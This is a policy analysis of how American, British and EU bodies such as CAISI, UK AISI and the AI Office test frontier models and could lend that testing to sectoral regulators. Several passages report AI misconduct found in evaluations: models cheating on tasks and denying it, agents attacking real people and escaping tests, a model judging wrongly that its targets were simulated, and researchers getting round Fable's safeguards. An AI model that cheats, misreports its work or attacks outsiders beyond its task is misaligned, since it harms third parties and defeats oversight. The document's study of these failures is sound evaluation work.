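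CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method developed for marking exams. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI reported abilities on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 solves a task half the time, the method predicts that Opus 4.6 will solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

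This was a good independent check of a developer's evidence, and a regulator could learn from it. A manufacturer that picks its own benchmarks can report accurate scores and still make its product look better than it is. An FDA reviewer could deal with that by committing to a list of tests before seeing the manufacturer's results and keeping some of the questions private.

CAISI's evaluation of V4 did not cover deception or reliability with ordinary users. If a company built an insulin chatbot on V4, CAISI's scores would show the FDA that the model does well on science questions, but not how often the chatbot's answers to patients describe a missed dose as harmless.

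### Whether CAISI has tested anything for a sectoral regulator

There is no public record of CAISI testing a model for the FDA, the FTC, the SEC or a bank supervisor, or lending staff to any of them. It may have done so privately, since many of its results are confidential and an FTC investigation would be too. But it has publicised its work with other agencies.

CAISI leads the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together government experts to test models for national security risks. In March 2026, the other members were the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War (formerly Defense), the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIH. One of the taskforce's stated goals is to pass its findings to partners in the "national security community". Sectoral regulators are not part of that community, so they would not automatically hear about a relevant finding.

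CAISI's other main government partner is GSA. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced their agreement, which covers USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out and adopt AI tools. MeriTalk's *GSA NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests. This could help the FDA or the SEC choose a chatbot for its own staff, who might also learn useful habits, such as checking an AI summary for missing facts, but nobody would be testing the products that the agency regulates.

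Each regulator has at most an indirect link to CAISI's work:

| Regulator | Closest known link | Limits of the link |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | NIH, another part of the health department, belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce | NIH carries out and funds research and does not authorise devices |
| FTC | The FTC planned to draw on GSA's expertise, and CAISI advises GSA | The help concerns AI that agencies use themselves |
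| SEC | NIST co-hosted a discussion of AI in financial services | The subject was barriers to adopting AI |
| Bank supervisors | The Treasury, which contains the OCC, has a role in the government's new testing framework | The framework covers only hacking |

NIST held the discussion on financial services alongside others on healthcare and education. It wanted a list of evaluation projects for CAISI that would make AI easier to adopt. Regulators could still gain from these projects, because a hospital is more likely to buy an AI tool if a credible test shows it is safe. However, a project that starts from barriers to adoption will probably concentrate on faults that put buyers off, and it may overlook deception because buyers often don't notice it.

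Bank supervisors may have some hands-on experience of their own. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that the Federal Reserve and the OCC had paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks while regulators and banks tested the latest models. However, the concern was software weaknesses rather than misleading answers.

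The FDA has found research help outside CAISI. The University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes joint work on why AI models in devices become less accurate over time and on cybersickness, the nausea some people get from virtual reality headsets. Both problems matter to device reviewers, but neither project examines how chatbots behave.

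### Benchmarks and guidelines that regulators could borrow

CAISI's partnership with Scale AI produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

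Scale had asked the government which national security area to start with, and the government chose chemistry. A Scale executive said the company could do the same "across any domains that they care about". Scale sells testing services, so it has an interest in more such work, but the offer is reasonable. The FDA has doctors who could write 600 questions about insulin, and Scale has people who could turn them into a test. If a chatbot gave no dangerous answers to 600 independent questions, the FDA could rule out a failure rate above about 0.5%, which would be a useful first check.

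In July 2026, NIST launched another platform, which a different division runs. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, researchers volunteer their models for testing on data that NIST keeps hidden so developers cannot train on the answers. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Hidden test data, an idea raised in the FDA's August discussion paper, would suit that agency. NIST plans to add more tasks to its platform, and AI-drafted chest X-ray reports would be a natural choice. The platform would measure the reports' accuracy but would not by itself distinguish error from deception.

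NIST's written guidance may be the most useful thing it currently offers sectoral regulators. A draft on automated evaluations covers how to make tests valid, transparent and repeatable. Two other documents cover statistics and monitoring models after release. An SEC examiner could use them to question a brokerage about its tests without having access to any model, but would still need skill that the guidance can't provide to recognise a bad answer.

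### CAISI's money and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress. It also has a $10 million loan from the federal technology modernisation fund, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Press comparisons put UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million.

Even so, CAISI could probably afford some work for regulators. Suppose it ran one product test every three months for each of the FDA, the FTC, the SEC and the OCC, with five people spending 20 working days on each test. The 16 tests a year would take 1,600 person-days, or about seven people working for a year. At $250,000 per person including overheads, that would cost about $1.8 million, or 12% of CAISI's money for 2026, plus computing. The four regulators could easily share the cost.

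Finding seven people might be harder. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead language model alignment at OpenAI. But skilled people have reasons to leave. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months. As of November, the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director.

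CAISI has also changed its name twice. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump. In autumn 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The loss of published results affects regulators more directly than the new names do. In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some work involving CAISI still reaches the public, such as the DualChem results, which Scale released itself. But a bank examiner can no longer look up what CAISI found in the model behind a bank's chatbot. CAISI could share a report privately if its agreement with the developer allowed it, but the examiner would first have to know that the report existed.

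### Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked agencies to design a voluntary system for examining the most powerful models before release. The order grew out of concern about AI and cybersecurity. Under the order, national security officials develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the NSA decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models".

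A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". These organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early to strengthen their defences. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the government must consult. The full 30 days would include about 21 working days, roughly what the European code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, but the government may get less.

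Agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers only cybersecurity and that officials were still discussing the next steps.

Outsiders can't tell which models the framework applies to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order contains no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The federation also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that NIST publish the criteria for partners and that federally funded research centres check the standards, since they do not depend on developers' money.

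The government has a fair reason to keep the benchmark secret, because developers could train for a published test and attackers might learn from it. That reason is much weaker for the criteria. A small bank that wanted early access to a model to repair its software would need to know how to qualify.

The framework gives sectoral regulators very little. A model that is mediocre at hacking might not count as covered, but it could still mislead thousands of patients. The Treasury takes part in the classified benchmarking, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, and the OCC might learn something that way. The order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses. The clearinghouse is meant to help community banks and rural hospitals, among others, according to Congressional Black Caucus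 Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It could make banks safer from attack, but examiners would learn nothing from it about what a bank's chatbot tells customers.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after the order, the government blocked access to a frontier model. The episode is the best available evidence on whether CAISI's evaluations affect decisions. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, to a small group of partners.

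Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on models and access to them "unprecedented". The licence requirement covered any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

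Anthropic tested how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small, older Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the technique gave attackers nothing new. This kind of comparison is quick to run, and an independent evaluator could have done it before the government acted. Anthropic badly wanted its models back on sale, so a published CAISI result would have been much more convincing than Anthropic's own.

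Officials disagree with journalists about CAISI's part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. He also said no other agency had reviewed the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved and that the outcome depended on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the tests seem to have had little effect on what followed.

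The two accounts are partly compatible. CAISI might have reported that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking, as Anthropic said of Mythos, and an official could reasonably cite that finding in support of controls. But it would not explain why the government included Fable, whose safeguards were meant to block that ability. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the versions of Fable's safeguards from before and after the bypass and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI had reached that view of the original safeguards by 12 June, the department overrode its own evaluator. If CAISI reached it later, the department acted before the most relevant test was complete.

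Testing may have mattered more when the government lifted the controls. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the filter. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models four days later. But the commerce secretary's announcement cited the export control bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Transformer reports that the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff had also pressed the department to restore access. Without CAISI's report, outsiders can't tell how much the test influenced the decision and how much the pressure did.

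The episode also made the framework look less voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the June order. The threat of export controls may lead developers to work with CAISI, but those controls address the spread of dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model misleads bank customers would have little reason to fear them.

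CAISI's findings might carry more weight with a sectoral regulator than they did in the export controls decision. The FDA has a formal procedure for weighing test results, and its reviewers have to record the reasons for a decision. The export controls came in a private letter, which the government had not published when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared. An FDA official would find it harder to ignore a CAISI test of an insulin chatbot without being noticed, at least if the test was in the file.

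### Reporting to the White House

CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. The AP's November story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), describes two views of the change. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think CAISI might gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

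The export controls somewhat support the hopeful view. CAISI was formally separate from the White House in June, and decision-makers could apparently ignore it. If its staff had been briefing them directly, someone might have asked, before Anthropic had to shut Fable down, whether weaker models could do the same thing.

But the critics' worry is more serious because CAISI no longer publishes its assessments. A White House office can now withhold an unwelcome result, and researchers can't compare the government's announcements with CAISI's original findings. CAISI could therefore have more influence and still be a poor source of evidence for everyone else.

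This would be especially awkward for a regulator that has to defend its decisions in court. Suppose the FTC relied on a CAISI test in a case against Anthropic. The company's lawyers would want to know who at the White House had seen the results first and whether anyone had asked for changes. The FTC might be unable to answer, and it would have no published report to show that the test was sound.

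## How regulators in the United Kingdom and European Union share testing expertise

Like CAISI, UK AISI cannot regulate anyone, but it has far more money and staff, and it was still publishing tests of frontier models in December 2026. Britain is a good place to look for evidence on whether a central evaluator can help sectoral regulators. The European Union has gone further by giving a central office legal power over the models themselves.

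### UK AISI's money, staff and access

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers.

One published comparison, which leaves out CAISI's federal loan, puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer counts this year's half of the loan and puts the ratio at almost six. It also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

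The gap in funding will probably grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October. If the government spread this evenly over three years, the annual budget would rise by about 60%.

UK AISI's access to models is less secure than its budget. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model without new legislation. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, which *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes as a first.

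A 17-day gap could easily use up all the time available to test a model before release. It would matter much less to a regulator checking whether a bank's chatbot misleads customers, because the regulator could test the finished product through the bank.

Other bodies can use UK AISI's software whether or not a developer cooperates. Its free testing framework, Inspect, has three main parts: a dataset of situations, a "solver" that takes the model through each one, and a "scorer" that marks the result. A financial regulator could fill the dataset with questions from real complaints and write a scorer that checks whether a chatbot mentioned a fee. Inspect would save the regulator's engineers a lot of work, but someone who knows the rules on selling investments would still have to decide which omissions are misleading. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and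 independent evaluators already use Inspect, including some in the United States.

### What its 2026 tests found

UK AISI's most relevant test for sectoral regulators checked whether models cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the institute gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. A customer-service agent makes a similar false statement about its own work when it says it has opened a dispute but hasn't.

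Most of the institute's other prominent tests concern hacking. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

By December, newer models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder simulation with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what an attacker could do with an unprotected model, not with the public product.

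Such tests can be expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) describes a briefing in which the institute warned that low-budget evaluations can make a model look less capable than it is. This warning applies less to a regulator measuring how a chatbot usually behaves. The regulator should give the chatbot about as much computing power as customers' conversations use, because more would make the test less realistic.

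In July, agents attacked real people during tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which led to a closer study of how models behave. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was behind the worst case, an attempt to get malicious code into a software project, and the incident caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original test as a simulation, ran Mythos 5 in it, read the model's reasoning, and separately asked it what the task allowed. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were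 particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

A model's answer to a direct question about its rules is therefore weak evidence of what it will do. A bank examiner who asks a customer-service agent whether it may discourage disputes could get a perfect answer and learn very little about how the agent behaves. On evaluation awareness, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model thought the situation was fake, though a developer might dismiss it for that reason. Their recommendation seems right, since a model that mistakes a real person for a simulated one can do damage.

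The AI Security Institute used a similar simulation to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A language model simulated the whole environment, so the attacks could not reach anyone. A regulator could use the same set-up to test an agent without building an isolated network, but the agent might notice that the environment was simulated.

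### The National Cyber Security Centre

UK AISI's best-documented partner in government is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their systems. UK AISI consulted the NCSC, whose staff know how real attackers work, when building its harder simulations, and the NCSC can use the results in its advice.

In early December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, by the security firm fromIT, the NCSC now thinks cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. It wants organisations to take the same precautions as before, but faster.

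Several regulators of essential services, such as energy and water, inspect companies using the Cyber Assessment Framework from the NCSC, which is not itself a regulator. An inspector who does not know how to test a frontier model can therefore still ask a water company whether it has updated its risk analysis. This works because UK AISI has measured how well the latest models can attack a network, which matters to every operator. A similar arrangement for deception would need a body like the NCSC that could turn a finding about false statements into questions for banks and hospitals.

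UK AISI and the NCSC are also working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government may add AI incidents and near misses to the reporting rules for essential services. Those reports could give sectoral regulators evidence of failures that customers never noticed, which they mostly lack now.

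The Cabinet Office also describes pilots in which the government used frontier models to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its own systems. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reported an earlier total in June. Departments that took part will have learned what the models are good at. But they tested government software, so the pilots do not show that their staff can find faults in a model.

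UK AISI's advice has also reached ministers quickly. Its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter aloud at a parliamentary hearing the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The same day, he announced a cabinet committee on AI and offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to developers (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement does not mention lending that expertise to Britain's own medicines, data protection or financial regulators.

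### Four sectoral regulators

Transformer reports that UK AISI feeds into "regulatory regimes", but it names no regulator. The institute does not appear to have publicly tested a product for the medicines, communications, data protection or financial regulator, or announced that it was lending staff to any of them. Like anyone else, all four can use its software and read its published results. The institute may also help them privately, especially where a test involves an unreleased model.

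The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has its own scheme for medical AI, called the AI Airlock. Companies try out products under the agency's supervision, and both sides learn what evidence a future application would need. The first group included a tool that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions from clinical guidelines. Testing such a tool for invented answers is similar to the testing an insulin chatbot would need. But the companies do most of the testing, and they take part voluntarily, as in the FCA's Live Testing.

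Ofcom, the communications regulator, may be the best equipped of the four. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can order a regulated service to carry out a test and let Ofcom watch the results remotely, whereas the FTC probably cannot require a company to run a new experiment. If the Act covers a chatbot, Ofcom could order its owner to run 3,000 conversations with simulated 13-year-olds and show Ofcom's staff the results. Ofcom also said in 2025 that it had about 60 AI experts.

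Ofcom's power is limited because the Act deals mainly with illegal content and harm to children. A chatbot that misled adults about its own work would usually fall outside it. Parliament also wrote the Act largely with social media and search engines in mind, and it only partly covered private conversations with a chatbot. DSIT reports that the government has taken legislative action to make chatbots comply.

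The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has already investigated a chatbot built on a frontier developer's technology. In 2023, it provisionally found that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its My AI chatbot, particularly to children. It closed the case in May 2024 after Snap produced a better risk assessment. The supervision was useful, but the dispute was about Snap's assessment, and a company can write a thorough assessment without knowing how often its chatbot persuades a child to reveal private information.

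The FCA, a financial regulator, chose a private company, Advai, as the technical partner for its Live Testing scheme. This may have been sensible, because Advai can work with individual banks over several months, while UK AISI has other priorities. The choice shows that even a regulator in a country with a strong central evaluator may look elsewhere for help with ordinary products.

Lending one full-time specialist to each of the four regulators would take up at most 4% of UK AISI's technical staff. But the specialists most useful to a regulator would probably be the hardest to spare, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff, whom they call the institute's most critical asset. They would prefer the institute to help set requirements for private testing firms, which the national accreditation service could then certify. That would go beyond UK AISI's current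 remit, so ministers would have to widen it.

### British schemes to pool regulators' skills

Ofcom, the ICO and the competition authority set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. The medicines regulator is not a member. The forum lets the four agencies work on shared problems without merging their powers.

A 2022 paper from the forum distinguishes between checking a company's governance of an algorithm, measuring the algorithm's effects from its inputs and outputs, and examining how it works inside. Most of the regulators' work on frontier models checks governance, whereas a shared test of a chatbot would measure its effects. If the same chatbot sells investments, collects personal data and talks to children, three regulators could use one set of 10,000 conversations, each with its own grading instructions.

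The forum's most visible AI project was its AI and Digital Hub, a pilot that began in April 2024 and gave companies informal answers to questions that involved more than one regulator. This could help a start-up avoid conflicting advice from four regulators. The regulators also learned what companies were planning, but they relied on the companies' descriptions, and the Hub did not test any models.

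UK funding for regulators' AI expertise has been modest. In February 2024, the government announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills and tools. If a dozen regulators had shared it equally, each would have received about £830,000, enough to employ six or seven specialists for a year at £125,000 each including overheads. That could pay for one good testing team, but it is hard to recruit specialists to a team with only a year's funding. The House of Commons science committee called the sum "clearly insufficient" that May. In January 2025, a government-commissioned plan again recommended funding regulators to expand their AI capabilities and called some of the needs urgent.

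These judgements are about the size of the funding and contain little about what regulators achieved with it. A useful assessment would count how many regulators can now run a behavioural evaluation and how many tests they have completed, and check whether any test changed a decision. UK AISI's £66 million a year is more than six times what the government announced for all the regulators together.

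### The EU's AI Office and national authorities

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities police most AI in products and services. Many of these authorities are existing regulators of medical devices, banks or other sectors.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can start by demanding documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether a developer is complying, the office can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can require the developer to give access to the model through an interface or, if necessary, to the source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales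 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On paper, the AI Office has three of the five parts of technical capacity: the power to require tests, access to the model and the means to act. UK AISI has the other two, staff and tools, and depends on goodwill for access.

Suppose a national authority investigates the insulin chatbot after hospitals report that it told patients a missed dose was harmless. The manufacturer licensed the model and cannot explain the fault. The Act as passed in 2024 offers the authority several kinds of help:

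| Source of help | What the authority could get | State of the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, on request | Relevant information about the underlying model, within 30 days | The office can now compel developers to provide it |
| Joint work with the AI Office | An evaluation of a general-purpose system that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose | The power exists, but no completed case appears to be public |
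| Scientific panel | Advice from independent experts, possibly for a fee | The panel exists and has up to 60 members |
| Union AI testing support structures | Tests, and technical or scientific advice | The Commission does not appear to have designated any |

The 30-day route is a clear improvement on the voluntary file that the FDA has suggested, because a European authority can ask the AI Office, which has legal powers, to get the information. The authority must first try to get it by other means. The AI Office then shares what it considers relevant to the authority's case.

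However, the information may not answer the authority's question. If the developer never measured how its model responds to anxious patients, the AI Office has no result to pass on. The Office is allowed to evaluate the model only to check the developer's compliance or investigate risks on a European scale, and one faulty insulin chatbot might not meet either condition. The authority would then have to test the chatbot itself, which it has the power to do, or find a laboratory that could.

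If a company's documents do not show whether a high-risk system has broken the law, a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality or data protection authority, can also ask the national authority to organise a test. This is a sensible way to share skills, because the rights body understands discrimination and does not have to employ engineers, but it depends on the national authority having testers.

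### Who would run the European tests

The Commission has said that the AI Office has more than 125 staff. They include lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, so the number who could design a behavioural evaluation must be considerably smaller. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

In 2025, the AI Office sought to buy some of the expertise by inviting bids for about €9 million of technical help on subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. Of these, manipulation is the closest to deception. The money would pay for many tests of chatbots, but it is only about an eighth of what UK AISI spends in a year. The office would also need its own specialists to judge the contractors' work.

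The lack of testing support structures matters most to small national authorities. The EU already has large AI testing facilities for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities, but it set them up mainly to help companies develop products. A facility that had helped a manufacturer prepare a chatbot would be a poor choice to investigate that chatbot. The Commission also has a research centre in Seville that studies online platforms' algorithms, and its staff would be an obvious starting point for a facility that works only for regulators.

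National authorities' capacity is hard to measure. The Act requires them to have permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, and to report on their resources to the Commission every two years. Those reports could be better evidence than America's AI inventories if they counted people who can test models. But many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing most duties on high-risk AI until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. A delay would give authorities more time to recruit, but governments could also use it as a reason to put off funding the new staff.

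### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first known use of its new powers concerns the incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

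The question about external evaluation could be especially useful because the answers might show which outside testers had access to a model, for how long, and what they were not allowed to examine. The AI Office could then judge how much of a developer's safety case depends on the developer's own tests.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

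Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the two incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for deliberate trials outside a laboratory. The agents reached real companies, but neither developer meant them to leave the test. The Commission may have a better argument about the models already on sale. A developer that learns its agents will attack outsiders has reason to reassess similar products that customers are using, and it would be hard to describe a failure to do so as research.

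So far, the inquiries resemble the FTC's, with officials asking for records and companies supplying them. They are also slow compared with the pace of new model releases. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and by December UK AISI had tested both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the AI Office opened a formal case in January, it might spend months studying a model that few people still used.

The AI Office could avoid some of this delay by testing the current models itself. UK AISI has published its simulation method, which does not need a live network, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The AI Office could require access to a model, where UK AISI can only request it, and then use British methods to check whether the model still attacks people outside its task.

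## Whether testing should sit in each agency, a central body or private evaluators

Britain has put its specialist testers in one institute, and the EU has put its powers over general-purpose models in one office. The United States could also pool its testers, perhaps in an enlarged CAISI. It could instead build a team inside each regulator, or rely on private organisations, as several 2026 proposals would.

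### The case for one shared team

The simplest reason to pool testers is that they are scarce. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expect people who can run scientifically valid tests on frontier models to be the scarcest resource for any new oversight body, because private companies employ more and more of them. If the government could hire forty such people, a single team could include several who can interpret a model's internal activity, while four teams of ten might have only one between them.

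But an agency that sends all its experts to a shared team cannot judge the results it gets back. Suppose the team tells the FDA that an insulin chatbot gave no dangerous answers in 3,000 conversations. An official who has never run such a test might not ask how many different scenarios the team used, or how many dangerous answers the grader missed. Supporters of pooling can fairly reply that judging a test takes far less work than running one, so each agency needs only a couple of specialists, but that still means each agency needs some experts of its own.

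The same few models are also used in products in every sector. If one of them tends to misreport its own work, a shared team could find the fault once and warn four regulators. Developers would have to negotiate access with only one body.

However, whoever employs the shared team will decide what it tests. CAISI has mostly served national security agencies, and a bank supervisor who wanted a chatbot tested in the month a powerful new hacking model appeared would probably have to wait. The regulators could pay for a fixed number of the team's working days each year and choose the products themselves. That would keep a busy director from putting off their requests, but the White House could still move the team to other work.

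The last premise is that tests of general behaviour carry over between sectors. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this. The FDA can combine thousands of patients' experiences with a hip implant because the implants are all alike. But companies can change a language model's risks by adapting it or building it into a larger system, so a result for one product may not apply to another. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly concludes that FDA-style review suits finished applications best, because it may be impossible to identify every harm from a foundation model in advance.

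This objection is stronger for some behaviours than for others. A test of whether a model admits that a tool has failed would be much the same for a drug database as for a bank's dispute system. Judging whether an omission is misleading requires knowledge of the sector, such as which fees or side effects matter. A shared team could therefore run the tool-failure test itself and help each regulator write its own test for omissions.

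There is little direct evidence on how well even the tool-failure test would carry over from one sector to another. A shared team could check this fairly cheaply by running it on medical, brokerage and banking products built on the same few models. If the models ranked in the same order in every sector, one general test would be useful to all the regulators.

### The case for testers inside each agency

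A regulator's own testers would work beside people who know the harms that occur in their field. The testers could read complaints and examination files that the agency might not be allowed to share with outsiders, and could help investigators decide what to demand from a company. They would also have to answer to the officials who use their results.

Separate teams are less likely to all miss the same problem. If a central team's grader misses a certain kind of misleading answer, it will miss it in every sector, whereas four teams using different methods might notice that their results disagree. Separate teams also spread the political risk. When the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, every agency that relied on them lost access at once.

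The main disadvantage is that each team would be small, so if two of its ten people leave, the agency may lose its only specialist in some method. The four agencies would also compete for the same recruits, and the OCC and the SEC can pay more than the FDA or the FTC. Each agency would have to build its own tools and negotiate its own access to models.

### Four teams of ten or one team of forty

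A rough estimate shows how much pooling might save for the FDA, the FTC, the SEC and the OCC. Several of the inputs are guesses:

| Assumption | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one person | $250,000 a year | The top of the ordinary federal pay scale is a little under $200,000; the rest is a guess at benefits and overheads |
| Working time | 220 days a year | Weekdays minus holidays and leave |
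| Work per test | 200 person-days | Five people for the 20 business days in the European code, plus a guess of 100 person-days for preparation |
| Staff who maintain tools, security and access | 3 in each team of ten, or 5 in a team of forty | Guess |
| Specialists who judge borrowed results | 2 in each agency | The field expert and statistician needed to review a test |
| Computing for one agent test | $104,000 | 30,000 trials, using the token counts in *Risky-Bench*, current Claude Fable 5.2 prices and the grading costs in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* |
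| Agent tests | 16 a year | Guess of four for each agency |

Forty people cost $10 million a year whether they work in four separate teams or one shared team. The separate teams would have 28 people free to run tests, enough for about 31 tests a year. The shared team would have 35, enough for about 38.

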